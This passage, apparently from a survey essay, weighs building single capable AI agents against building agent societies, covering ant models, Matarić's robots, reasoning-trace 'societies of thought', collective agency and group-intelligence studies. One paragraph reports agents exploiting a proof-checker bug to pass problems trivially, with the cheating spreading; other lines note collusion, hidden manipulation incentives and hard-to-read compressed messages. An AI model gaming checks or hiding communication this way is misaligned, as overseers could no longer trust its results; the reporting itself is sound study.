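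Large language models look like a counterexample to the argument from social origins. In basic training, a model learns by predicting text, with no other agents present, and this has produced the most general abilities of any artificial system so far. Evans and colleagues answer that people wrote the text to communicate with each other, so every parameter (an adjustable number in the model) is "a compressed residue of communicative exchange".

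They are right about where the ability came from. But if a model can learn from the records of a human society, engineers can build an able agent without first building an artificial society. The remaining dispute is whether the human records will be enough. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues expect them to become a bottleneck as models use up text faster than people write it.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues are less sure in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond the human level. They cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade, but they think developers may find ways round the shortage. A model can use extra computation to search for better answers than it would give at once, and the next model can train on the results. They also list recent AI work that went beyond anything in the human record, including faster ways to multiply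 matrices and a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids.

Such results make it hard to argue that a model trained on human text is limited to what people already know. They do not answer the double-slit example, because a computer can check a proof without observing the world, while someone had to run the experiment to see the stripes. But an agent that needs experimental results needs a laboratory, which it could use without other agents.

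### A solitary machine in a world without others

Other critics object mainly to the problems AI researchers choose to work on. Allan Dafoe and colleagues complained in *Nature* in 2021 that the field had long shown "a kind of methodological individualism". Its standard problem, they wrote in a passage reproduced in The Living Library's *Cooperative AI*, is a single machine in a non-social environment. Even the best-known results with several agents came mostly from two-player games of pure conflict, such as chess, Go and poker. These games attract researchers because people admire them and success is easy to measure, but pure conflict is very rare elsewhere. Dafoe and colleagues recommend more research on cooperative games, norms, and the social tools and infrastructure that promote cooperation, according to a University of Waterloo page.

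Dafoe and colleagues called the solitary machine a sensible starting point for the field, since an agent, like an infant, must first learn to deal with its surroundings. This supports building the individual first, but the comparison is odd because an infant does that learning among people who feed it, talk to it and show it things.

Amanda Prorok, a roboticist at Cambridge, calls for collectives of diverse, specialised robots that learn to work together from the outset, in a *Science Robotics* editorial that Gardner (2025) describes. She thinks that agents can acquire some skills only by learning socially, and that a specialist trained among others better understands its own limits, and so when it needs help. Cognition's small programming model lacked this skill and was bad at judging when to consult a stronger model.

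Prorok also objects to the resources that large general models require. Each further improvement takes disproportionately more data and energy, and the models can need hundreds of gigabytes of memory and respond too slowly to control a robot's rapid movements. The delay is a serious problem for robots, but the objection about resources is less lasting, because Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. Specialists also use fewer resources only when the work divides cleanly among them.

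Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, accept that solitary training can produce great ability, but worry about what happens when the agent enters a world that reacts to it. In their imagined example, three competing reservation systems learn to make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing programs raise prices to match the apparent demand. Although each system does its own job well, hundreds of people cannot get dinner while tables stand empty in restaurants that are officially full.

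Trivedi and colleagues call this kind of optimisation self-undermining. The harder an agent exploits patterns in past data, the more reason it gives others to change their behaviour, and the sooner the patterns disappear. The delivery robots that kept switching corridors had the same problem on a small scale. Trivedi and colleagues expect solitary methods to remain effective in narrow domains, where little responds to the agent's actions.

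Genewein and colleagues point out that the set of all possible tasks includes cooperative ones, so in principle a system trained to do well at everything would take other agents into account. They agree that, in practice, scoring models on many mostly static tests will probably not be enough. Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind co-wrote the Genewein report and the papers by Trivedi and by Duéñez-Guzmán, so the agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it would be from independent groups.

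### Ants

The argument for simple members usually begins with insects. In *Go to the Ant* (1997), Parunak noted that some designers build agents that reason about their coordination much as people would. Parunak thought this brought back the complexity that programmers had spent decades trying to escape by dividing software into small, self-contained parts, and took ant colonies as a sign that such reasoning was unnecessary.

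A simulated ant can forage by following five rules. It avoids obstacles. It wanders at random, but with a bias towards any nearby scent. If it is carrying food, it drops scent as it walks. If it finds food and isn't already carrying any, it picks the food up, and if it reaches the nest with food, it puts the food down.

Ants together make something like a map, though no single ant has one. They wander until one finds food and carries it home, leaving a scent trail. Only ants carrying food drop scent, so every trail leads to a food source. Other ants drift towards the trail, find the food and strengthen the scent on their way back. They stray a little as they walk, which creates short cuts across the bends, so the trail straightens with use. When the food is gone, no ant renews the scent and it evaporates. The finished trails form a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects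 the nest with all the food.

Biologists call this kind of indirect coordination stigmergy. The ants change their surroundings and respond to the changes, so they do not need to meet or know each other's plans. Unlike the two box-pushing robots, whose information was private, ants leave some of theirs on the ground, where any other ant can use it.

Ants also sort the contents of their nests, keeping eggs with eggs and larvae with larvae. In the model that Parunak describes, an ant remembers roughly its last ten steps. Let f be the fraction of those steps at which it met an object of the same kind as the one in front of it or in its jaws. The chances that it picks an object up or puts one down are

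pick up = (k₁ / (k₁ + f))²,  put down = (f / (k₂ + f))²,

where k₁ and k₂ are constants. If k₁ is 0.1 and k₂ is 0.3, the chances are as follows.

| Similar objects in the last ten steps | Chance of picking up | Chance of putting down |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 25% | 6% |
| 5 | 3% | 39% |

An ant that finds a lone egg among larvae will almost certainly take it away, and will probably carry it until the ant has passed other eggs. Small clusters therefore shrink and large ones grow, even though no ant knows what the final arrangement will be.

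These results come from programs that give simulated ants a set of rules and check whether the colony behaves like a real one. Parunak called the method suggestive rather than conclusive, because different rules might produce the same behaviour and the experimenter judges the likeness subjectively. These limits are acceptable to an engineer, since a delivery system does not have to work the way ants do.

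Parunak also saw an advantage in having many agents. An engineer who builds a hundred agents with ten behaviours each has to program only 1,000 behaviours, but the agents can combine them in 10¹⁰⁰ ways. The same multiplication makes joint planning difficult, and it helps the engineer only if someone finds rules that lead the group to the few useful combinations.

### Matarić's robots

In *Interaction and Intelligent Behavior*, Matarić (1994) tested simple rules on 20 real mobile robots, each about a foot long. Each robot had five basic behaviours: wandering without collisions, following another robot, gathering together, spreading out and heading for a particular place. Matarić ran at least 50 trials of each behaviour, on the robots and in a simulator with up to 50 agents, and then combined the behaviours in two ways.

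Matarić produced flocking by having each robot move according to a weighted sum of the movements from several behaviours. Gathering kept the robots from drifting apart, spreading out kept them from crowding, safe wandering steered them round obstacles, and homing moved the flock towards its goal. With suitable distances, safe wandering also kept the robots far enough apart, so Matarić could leave out the separate spreading behaviour.

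In the runs Matarić illustrates, flocks of four or five robots crossed the workspace without a leader. When one robot's position sensors failed, it fell behind, and the other four closed the gap and kept going. A flock that met a barrier split in two and rejoined on the other side. Flocks of four or fewer were less stable than larger ones.

The robots foraged by switching between behaviours instead of adding them together. They had to find pucks and bring them home. Each robot used a table based on five yes-or-no conditions, including whether it was at home, had a puck or was crowded by other robots. The table listed one behaviour for each of the 32 possible combinations. For example, a robot that had a puck and was away from home headed home if it had room, but moved away from the others if it was crowded.

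Groups of six or seven robots typically collected about two-thirds of the pucks in 15 minutes. The search was slow because the robots did not remember where the pucks were. But they scattered the pucks by knocking into them, which made it easier for a wandering robot to bump into one. Matarić had not designed this effect and thought that standard mathematical models would have missed it.

A single robot could have done the whole job. Matarić reports that groups always did better than one robot, but that getting out of each other's way became more important as the groups grew. The comparison did not give the single robot and the groups equal total resources. A more impressive result is that, for gathering and spreading out, robots following local rules took only a constant factor longer than they would have under a central controller with complete knowledge.

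Because the robots were so simple, Matarić also had to choose their behaviours, the weights and the conditions herself. In later experiments, a smaller group of robots learned for themselves which behaviour to use when foraging. Neither a reward for bringing a puck home nor a series of rewards for intermediate steps was enough to teach them the full set of choices. They learned it reliably only after Matarić added two running measures of progress, one for getting closer to home and one for getting away from a robot in the way.

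Groups like these can be robust, as the flock was when it lost a member, because no member is special. But they can also be brittle. A robot with a table for collecting pucks cannot work out what to do if the task changes. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues criticise swarm robotics for this, and say that methods that train agents to cooperate also tend to generalise poorly to new situations. This may not matter to someone who needs a thousand machines to do one known job, but it is a serious objection to groups of simple members as a route to general intelligence.

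### Clever members or obedient ones

Making the members cleverer is the obvious fix, but Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues concede that it has a drawback. A group coordinates its members partly by controlling what they experience, and clever members are harder to control than simple ones, though they may be more useful to the group.

They find the same trade-off in evolution. When cells combined into animals, or insects into colonies, the members usually became simpler and more dependent. Cells in organs cannot survive alone, and the specialised castes of social insects have smaller brains. Members that keep some independence can damage the group, as cancer cells do in a body and workers do in a colony when they reproduce for themselves. Bodies and colonies spend resources on policing such members.

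This puts the two arguments for starting with the society in conflict. Social life is supposed to produce capable individuals because members keep surprising one another. Members of a group that simplifies them to control them will surprise one another less, and Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues accept that this probably limits how much new data the group can produce. They treat human culture as the exception. People move between groups and keep their general abilities, while institutions influence them through reputation, punishment and pay.

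### The collective route to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues describe a route to superintelligence through large collectives of agents that are each already intelligent. They define AGI as a system about as capable as the median person at most cognitive tasks, and ASI as one that outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything people do. As a rough standard, an ASI should beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and should take perhaps a tenth of the time. Collectives of AGI agents are one of the four routes from AGI to ASI that they discuss. The others are more computing power and data, new kinds of AI, and AI that improves AI, and all four may run in parallel.

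The collective route does not require any agent to be a genius. If models stopped improving at about the human level, developers could still run more of them. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which accounts for better chips, higher spending and more efficient programs, grows about tenfold a year. If that continued for a decade, developers could run more than eight billion copies of a present-day model for every copy they can run now.

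Such a collective could be a fully automated company that acts as one agent, with aims that differ from those of its members. It could also be a market in which agents trade services and coordinate much of their work through prices, or a group directed by a central agent. Human organisations need layers of managers because people exchange information slowly, but an AI chief executive could, in effect, talk to every employee. That would bring the group closer to a single decision-maker with many bodies, which is the easier case in planning theory.

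All of this begins with agents as capable as people, so the route supports building the individual up to the human level first and organising societies after that, rather than beginning with simple agents.

Starting with the society might also fail to work. Human organisations benefit from doing many things at once and from having members with different skills. Genewein and colleagues say that AI collectives today often get only the first benefit, since a "specialist" is frequently a general model with different instructions. They leave open whether a crowd of nearly identical models can achieve more than that. When language models took majority votes, their shared errors cancelled much of the benefit of numbers, which is a bad sign. No one knows how many kinds of task a group can do better than its members. With a fixed budget, a growing group eventually loses more to coordination and communication.

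Genewein and colleagues also list seven bottlenecks that could slow progress to ASI more generally. Good training data may run out, or chips and energy may become too expensive, a particular problem for anyone running millions of agents. Neural networks may be insufficient. Research may get harder as people use up the easy discoveries, and governments or the public may decide to slow things down. The other two, the abstraction barrier and the evaluation problem, are more closely connected to collectives.

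The abstraction barrier is the hypothesis that systems trained on human work cannot form fundamentally new concepts. Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with no science from Newton onward. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity. They suggest that a large enough collective might still go far beyond the human level, even if none of its members could overcome the barrier. But numbers alone seem unlikely to help a collective form new concepts, since a million copies of the pre-Newtonian model would all lack the same ones. Human societies did develop those concepts, but it took millennia and constant testing against the physical world.

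Evaluation is difficult because developers need to score systems that are better than they are, and a large group of agents is good at finding faults in the scoring. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which agents at a simulated conference had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures. When the problems became too hard, one agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it rewrite a problem as a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, told the others about the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott. The experimenters thought the objectors could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it or call for help. Genewein and colleagues add that agents with such powers would need protection against collusion and persuasion.

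## The view that individual and society cannot be cleanly separated

Some researchers doubt that builders can tell individuals and societies apart, which they would need to do to choose which to build first. These researchers think that an individual, examined closely, is itself a society, and that a well-organised society behaves much like an individual.

### Minds made of mindless parts

Marvin Minsky gave this idea its best-known form in *The Society of Mind* (1986), a book of 270 short essays. He began developing the theory with Seymour Papert in the early 1970s and drew many of its ideas from trying to build a machine that could play with children's blocks, using a robot arm and a video camera. Even a seemingly single skill like stacking blocks requires the machine to have separate processes for finding a block, grasping it and letting go in the right place, none of which can build a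 tower alone. Minsky called such processes agents, although each is mindless, and held that a mind is a vast society of them.

The book offers a way of thinking about minds but does not try to prove it. An engineer could accept all of it and still build one robot before two, because the processes inside one robot already share its camera, its arm and its task.

Watson and Levin (2023), in *The collective intelligence of evolution and development*, make the stronger claim that individual and collective intelligence work by the same principles and lie on a continuum. Every animal consists of parts whose ancestors once lived separately. Its brain is a collective of unintelligent neurons, and its intelligence lies in how they are connected. When a rat learns to press a lever for food, its muscle and skin cells press the lever but cells in its intestine get the nourishment, so no single cell both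 acts and benefits. For the rat to learn, credit for the shared success has to go to the parts that contributed, as in Tumer and Wolpert's groups of agents.

Shared genes do not settle what counts as one individual. Watson and Levin point out that a colony of bacteria can be genetically uniform without being an individual, while a planarian, a kind of flatworm, is clearly an individual although its cells differ genetically. Connections between cells seem to matter more. Cells that lose their electrical links to the surrounding tissue may start to grow independently of it, as in cancer. Experimenters have suppressed this behaviour by artificially restoring the links, even in cells with strong cancer-causing mutations.

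How the parts depend on each other also matters. In the public goods game, the other agents' choices change how much an agent ends up with, but its best action is always to withhold. When the two robots meet in a corridor, each one's best action depends on the other's, since it should keep left if the other does and right if the other does. Scoring each robot's choice separately and adding the scores cannot distinguish a safe passing from a collision, because the two safe combinations together use the same four scores as the two collisions, so they cannot both score higher than the collisions. An artificial neural network needs an intermediate layer to handle such a case, and Watson and Levin infer that a group needs some depth of organisation too.

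They also argue that a group can become organised without being rewarded as a group. If a member that gains from being active strengthens its link from another member, the two will be active together more often, much as neurons that fire together become more strongly connected. But models of ecological communities built on this principle have not yet produced a new level of individual, and Watson and Levin call their framework speculative.

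Individuals and societies can lie on a continuum and still be very different at its ends. The cancer experiments suggest that the boundary of an individual is real but movable, and that it depends on how well the parts are connected. This fits the planning results, in which robots that shared all their observations formally became one agent.

### A society inside one model

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue that these traces resemble a conversation among several people. They gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models, including a close relative of each.

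Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked each trace for four conversational behaviours: asking and answering questions, shifting perspective, setting perspectives in conflict, and reconciling them. The share of traces containing questions and answers was about 35 percentage points higher for R1 than for its relative, and the difference for QwQ was about 46 points. Both figures control for the problem and the length of the trace. R1 also showed these behaviours more often on harder problems.

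The judge then divided each trace among "perspectives" and described their personalities and expertise. When R1 had to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", the judge found seven perspectives. One proposed new wordings, and another objected when a wording added something not in the original. The blog post *A Closer Look at the "Societies of Thought" Paper* estimates from the study's charts that reasoning models averaged 2.9 perspectives per trace and the other models averaged 1.4.

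Kim and colleagues tested the judge on transcripts of human debates without the speakers' names. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated closely with the true numbers (0.86). It assigned words to the right speaker 82% of the time when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. The judge can therefore count speakers when a text has them, but the test doesn't show that a reasoning trace has any, because a trace has no true number of speakers to compare with.

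These comparisons show that stronger reasoners write more dialogue, but do not establish that dialogue improves reasoning. Kim and colleagues tested for a causal effect in two ways, both on smaller models. In one test, a model with 8 billion parameters derived from R1 played Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The researchers found a feature, a pattern of internal activity, that accompanies words such as "Oh!" in conversation. When they strengthened it, accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8% and all four conversational behaviours increased. When they pushed it in the opposite direction, accuracy fell to 23.8%.

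The doubling may have more to do with surprise than with conversation. Strengthening a random conversational feature improved accuracy by only about 4 percentage points more than strengthening a random feature of another kind. The surprise feature also made the model check its results more often, which helps even without conversation, but by the study's own estimate, checking and similar habits explain less than a quarter of the gain.

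In the other test, Kim and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on Countdown, rewarding correct answers and correct formatting but not dialogue. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and its output more often included self-questioning and conflicts between perspectives. They then trained some copies on worked solutions before the reward training. The solutions covered the same problems and had the same answers, but were written either as dialogue or as monologue. After 40 steps of reward training, the copy trained on dialogue was right about 38% of the time and the copy trained on monologue 28%.

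This is the study's best evidence that conversational form matters, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. According to *A Closer Look*, the two Qwen versions ended with almost the same result, so dialogue mainly made learning faster. With a Llama model of similar size, the gap between the versions widened to 40% against 18% by step 150. Dialogue about Countdown also helped a model learn to spot political misinformation, but that model was compared with one that had studied no worked solutions, so the benefit may not have come from the dialogue.

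Evans and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the study, go too far when they write that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the large models' advantage. Neither causal test used R1 or QwQ, and *A Closer Look* reports that social behaviour accounts for only about 20% of the reasoning models' advantage in the study's statistical analysis.

Kim and colleagues decline to say whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) warn against reading human meaning into such text. A person may say "aha" because of a sudden change of mind, but they argue that when a model writes it, the only change for its next step is one more token of context. They do not object to research on how the extra text helps the model, so their warning applies more to the word "society" than to the experiments.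 *Beyond Semantics* (2025) concludes that traces can improve performance without having a meaning that readers can rely on. The models may simply have learned to use patterns of speech that are useful for reasoning.

Even if the social reading is right, this society is unusually easy to run. It lacks the main sources of difficulty in groups of agents, private information and private goals, because all the voices write into one context and training rewards them together for one answer. Developers also got this society by training a single model to answer correctly, as people who would build the individual first recommend.

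### Many copies of one model

Copies of a model are harder to classify as an individual or a group. In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo (2020) expected that anyone who trained a single AGI would have strong incentives to copy it many times and let the copies share what they learned. Ngo called many such AIs working together a collective AGI.

A collective of this kind differs from one machine made of modules because no central training process fits its members to a single objective. They cooperate when each benefits. It also differs from a team of specialists because its members may start out identical, and each could take on any role. But copies of one language model that have worked in separate contexts for a week may have different information and choose different next steps.

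Ngo compared such a collective with a single AGI that could do the same amount of intellectual work. People might find the collective easier to understand, because its members would need a standard language to communicate. It would also be easier to reorganise. But it might be harder to retrain, since trainers would have to work out which members deserved credit for a shared result. Members with different goals might make the collective less single-minded, or competition between them might push it towards dangerous behaviour. Ngo did not decide which was safer and thought the answer depended mainly on how the members were trained.

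Donald Hobson, commenting on Ngo's post, doubted that there is a real division between one AI and several, and compared drawing the line to deciding which icy lumps in space are planets. Two AIs might be identical bit for bit, share an ancestor in training, or have only a design in common, with many steps in between. Hobson suggested two ways to clarify the concept. One is to ask whether the parts have different goals, so that one might act randomly to keep another from predicting it. The other is to imagine cutting every cable between two sets of computers and ask whether both sides would keep pursuing goals.

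These tests can disagree. Two copies that work towards the same goal are one agent by the goal test but two by the cable test. The cable test also gives odd results in biology. Watson and Levin mention that an early human embryo can split and become two complete twins, but few people would count every unsplit embryo as two individuals.

Hobson also questioned whether restricting communication would make a collective easier to understand. Members limited to short messages would compress what they send, and well-compressed data looks like noise to anyone who cannot decompress it.

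In the same discussion, Wei Dai asked what Ngo meant by "safer". Ngo replied that the main arguments for danger rely on properties such as agency, so an AI with less of them should be less dangerous. Dai thought that probably only a few very specific designs were safe at all, and that some of those might be highly agentic. If so, we can't infer much about how dangerous an AI is from whether it is one agent or many.

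### A formal test for collective agency

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes treating a group as one agent if doing so correctly predicts what the group will do, including after someone changes its circumstances.

The test uses two models of the same situation. A detailed model includes every member, and a simple model replaces the group with a single agent that has a single goal. One rule, τ, translates detailed outcomes into simple ones. Another, ω, translates interventions, which are deliberate changes such as a new tax. The simple model is valid if, for every intervention y that ω can translate,

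P(τ(V)) in the detailed model after y = P(V*) in the simple model after ω(y),

where V stands for the variables of the detailed model, V* for those of the simple one, and P for their probabilities. An observer can intervene on the members and summarise what happens, or make the equivalent change to the imagined single agent. Both must give the same answer.

Without a further condition, the definition of an agent would include even a stone, which acts perfectly rationally if its goal is satisfied whatever it does. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if it changes its policy in some circumstances. They prove that, under certain conditions, a group whose members have fixed policies cannot be a non-trivial agent. Parunak's simulated ants always follow the same five rules, so they may form an intelligent colony without forming a non-trivial agent.

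The main worked example has five simulated countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's wellbeing is

aq − bq² − dQ²,

where q is pollution at home, Q is the world total, and a, b and d vary from person to person. Citizens thus gain from some pollution at home and lose from the world total. Taxes or campaigns then lower a for some of them. Jørgensen and colleagues gave each country a goal of the same form and trained a neural network to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in that goal.

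They compared three voting rules. The median rule chooses the middle vote, and the random dictator rule lets one randomly chosen citizen decide. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule charges voters for the cost their votes impose on others, which encourages honest voting. The table gives the average error in predicting pollution, summed over the five countries.

| Voting rule | Error if each country is one agent | Error if pollution is assumed not to change |
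|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Treating each country as an agent removed 95% of the error under the first rule and 89% under the median rule, but made predictions slightly worse under a random dictator. So whether a country behaves like one agent depends on how it combines its citizens' wishes, not just on who the citizens are. Part of the failure under a random dictator is expected, because random choices can't be predicted exactly. The simulation is a proof of concept, designed for simplicity more than realism.

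The same approach shows that the four agents in the public goods game are not one agent that wants the largest total. Such an agent would contribute whenever the organiser multiplied the pot by more than 1, but the four separate agents will contribute only if the multiplier is above 4, because each gets back a quarter of what its contribution produces. The one-agent model therefore predicts the wrong behaviour for any multiplier between 1 and 4.

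### What is left of the argument for the individual first

Engineers may choose whether to describe a system as one agent or several, but the description does not change what information each part has. Calling the two box-pushing robots one agent does not give either robot the other's sensor readings, nor does it give copies of a language model access to each other's contexts.

Changing how we describe agents also does not remove conflicts between their goals. Even if the four agents in the public goods game were copies of one model, each would still do best by withholding its contribution, as long as each served a different owner.

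Responsibility is more complicated because different purposes call for different boundaries. Evans and colleagues note that a corporation has a single legal standing although no member fully controls it. An injured customer can therefore sue the company without first finding out which employee was at fault. Engineers repairing a group of agents need finer boundaries. If the fault lies in the shared parameters, they can retrain the model and replace every copy. If one copy had a misleading context, they should correct that context. If the fault came from how the copies interacted, both repairs may fail.

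The claim that a society needs members now carries even less weight, since the members may themselves be societies. The practical claim still holds in a different form, which is that engineers should keep work within one pool of information and under one goal until the job requires dividing it. Cognition's later design, in which only one agent makes changes, comes close to this.

A result about a common kind of learning program weakens the prudential claim. In these programs, an actor chooses the actions that a critic rates highly, and the critic is trained only to predict rewards accurately. Neither part aims at the reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a simple version with one decision, the two together act as a single agent that does aim at the reward. The combined agent can therefore have an incentive to manipulate its surroundings that analyzing the two parts separately would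 not reveal. Engineers who test each member of a group alone could also miss such an incentive.

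## Do abler individuals make an abler group?

The case for building the individual first assumes that improving the members will improve the group they join. In people, abler members do make a group better, but only slightly. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) cites three earlier pooled analyses in which the average IQ of a group's members had a correlation of 0.28 with the group's performance. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in group performance that goes along with variation in average IQ, which is about 8%. The figure was even lower in a well-known experiment from 2010.

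### A general factor for groups

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor behind the scores general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for a similar factor in groups. They tested 699 people in 192 groups across two studies. In one, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiations over limited resources, then played checkers against a computer. In the other, 152 groups of two to five people did a wider range of tasks and finished by designing a building under strict rules. Everyone also took an individual intelligence test.

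Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest. A single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores in one study and 44% in the other, which is typical of intelligence tests for individuals. A group's score on this factor correlated at 0.52 with its result at checkers. The average intelligence of its members correlated at 0.18 with that result, which is too low to distinguish from chance with 40 groups.

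The table shows how closely various features of a group went with its score on the factor.

| Feature of the group | Correlation with the group factor |
|---|---|
| Members' average intelligence | 0.15 |
| Intelligence of the highest-scoring member | 0.19 |
| Share of women | 0.23 |
| Members' average social sensitivity | 0.26 |
| Unevenness of speaking turns | −0.41 |

Woolley and colleagues measured social sensitivity with a test in which people judge what someone is feeling from a picture of the eyes. Women scored higher on it, which largely explained why groups with more women did better. The figure for speaking turns, which comes from the groups that wore recording badges, means that groups did worse when a few people did most of the talking. Group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict the factor.

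The study is only weak evidence that social skill matters more to a group than intelligence, though people often cite it for this claim. Social sensitivity accounted for about 7% of the variation and average intelligence for about 2%, and with 192 groups that difference may be chance. On the design task, intelligence predicted the results of the 63 people who worked alone (a correlation of 0.33), but a group's average intelligence did not reliably predict its results (0.18). Working together may have cancelled out the benefit of being clever, but with so few people and groups, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

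### The replications

Rowe, Hattie and Hester found 14 studies of the group factor, covering 1,359 groups. Woolley and her co-authors reproduced it every time they tried, but every attempt by independent researchers failed, partly or completely.

The independent studies failed in different ways. Barlow and Dennis (2016), in *Not As Smart As We Think*, studied groups that worked together by computer and found no general factor. Bates and Gupta (2017) found one in three samples totalling 106 groups, but concluded that it was just the members' own intelligence. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) report in *High-performing teams* that individual IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences between those groups.

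The gap between 2% and 80% is too large to be only chance. Part of it probably comes from the tasks. Bates and Gupta used several that resemble ordinary IQ tests, such as finding missing letters and completing visual patterns, which one able member can often solve for the whole group. Woolley's groups also had to negotiate, and to type a text together without getting in each other's way. The statistics differed too, because Bates and Gupta fitted a model that estimates the abilities behind the test scores. Such a model is designed to remove the noise in short tests, so it tends to give stronger links than a plain correlation between scores.

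In LSE's *Do groups of smart people perform better than groups of less intelligent people?*, Barlow and Dennis also concluded that the effect of ability depends on the task. They thought clever members were enough for good group performance only on tasks that need no consensus, such as brainstorming. A brainstorming group's result is roughly the sum of its members' ideas, so an abler member adds to it directly, whereas in a joint decision that member has to persuade the others.

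Rowe, Hattie and Hester then pooled the studies that gave groups a further task after the main tests. Performance on that task had a correlation of 0.26 with the group factor and 0.06 with average IQ. The IQ figure is well below the 0.28 in the older analyses, but it comes from five samples and is compatible with values from −0.08 to 0.20. About 80% of the studies were too small to detect such correlations reliably.

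Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), including Woolley, replied with a larger analysis of 22 studies, covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. A single factor accounted for 44% of the variation, as before. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021), how a group worked together was about twice as important as its members' individual skill in predicting this factor.

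That comparison somewhat favours the group. The ways of working in Woolley's *Assessing collective intelligence in human groups* are effort, choice of strategy, and how well the group matches members' skills to the work. The testing platform records these during the test itself, so they are bound to be closely related to the group's score. The matching also depends on individual ability, since a group can't make good use of skills its members don't have.

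Rowe, Hattie and Munro object that all 22 studies came from the team's own testing programme, and that the analysis left out published work by others, most of which contradicts its findings. In their own experiment, with 85 students in 29 groups, two factors fitted the results better than one. Individual and group test scores predicted the students' marks for group assignments about equally well, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.47. Individual ability did much better here, though 29 groups is a very small sample.

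The original team has also changed its account. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) reanalysed the 22 studies and found that a hierarchy of three factors, for memory, attention and reasoning, describes them well. So researchers still dispute how group ability is structured and whether it is independent of the members' ability. The pooled figures suggest that abler members bring a small benefit on average, which varies greatly with the task, and none suggests that they make a group worse.

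### Intelligence tests for groups of programs

With software, researchers can run the same agents alone and together. Chmait, Dowe and colleagues did this in *Factors of Collective Intelligence* (2016), using a test in which agents move around a grid. Two objects, Good and Evil, also move around the grid, each in a repeating pattern. An agent earns points for being on or next to Good and loses points for being on or next to Evil. It can see only its own square and the eight around it. The best possible score per step is 1, and an agent that moves at random averages about 0.

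Some of the agents were local searchers, which step to the best square in sight and move at random if all look the same. Others learned by reinforcement during 100 practice rounds, using a standard method, Q-learning or Sarsa. Another, the "oracle", knew in advance where Good would go.

Chmait and colleagues gave the groups different ways to cooperate. Learners shared a single record of what they had learned. Local searchers could pool everything they saw, or leave false rewards on the grid for others to follow. They could also hold an auction at each step to let the agent that saw the highest reward direct the others, or follow an oracle whenever it was in sight. The table gives average scores for single agents and groups of ten. The grid sizes are calculated from the published measure of uncertainty.

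| Agents | About 100 squares | About 225 squares | About 900 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learner, alone | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Q-learners, shared table | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Sarsa learner, alone | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Sarsa learners, shared table | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Local searcher, alone | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Local searchers, false rewards | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Local searchers, auction | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
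| Local searchers, pooled sight | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Local searchers, following an oracle | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Oracle, alone | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

Abler members made an abler group when everything else stayed the same. Working alone, Sarsa learners did slightly better than Q-learners, and they kept their lead when the learners in each group shared a table. But when groups cooperated in different ways, the better individual could make the weaker group. On the smallest grid, a lone local searcher scored 0.34 and a lone Sarsa learner 0.27, but a group of local searchers that pooled what they saw scored 0.38 and the Sarsa group 0.45.

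On the largest grid, the method of cooperation mattered much more than the small differences between the ordinary agents. Local searchers that pooled what they saw were five times as effective as they were alone, while false rewards hardly helped. The benefit of working in a group also depended on the problem. When Chmait and colleagues started all the agents next to Good, so that none had to search for it, local searchers did no better in a group than alone, but learners still did. Chmait (2017), in *Understanding Collective Intelligence in Agent-Based Systems*, therefore warns that an agent's test score does not reliably predict how it will do on tasks of other difficulties.

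Following the oracle worked best on the smallest grid but did poorly on the largest. Chmait and colleagues conclude that relying on the best agent does not guarantee the best result. But the oracle itself was still excellent on the largest grid. Its followers did poorly because they could copy it only when it was within one square of them, which must have been rare among 900 squares.

The agents in these groups also never competed, because any number of them could share a square and collect the full reward. The group's score was the average of its members' scores, so it measures how much being in a group helps each member, but not whether the group can do something that no member could do alone.

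### Diversity against ability

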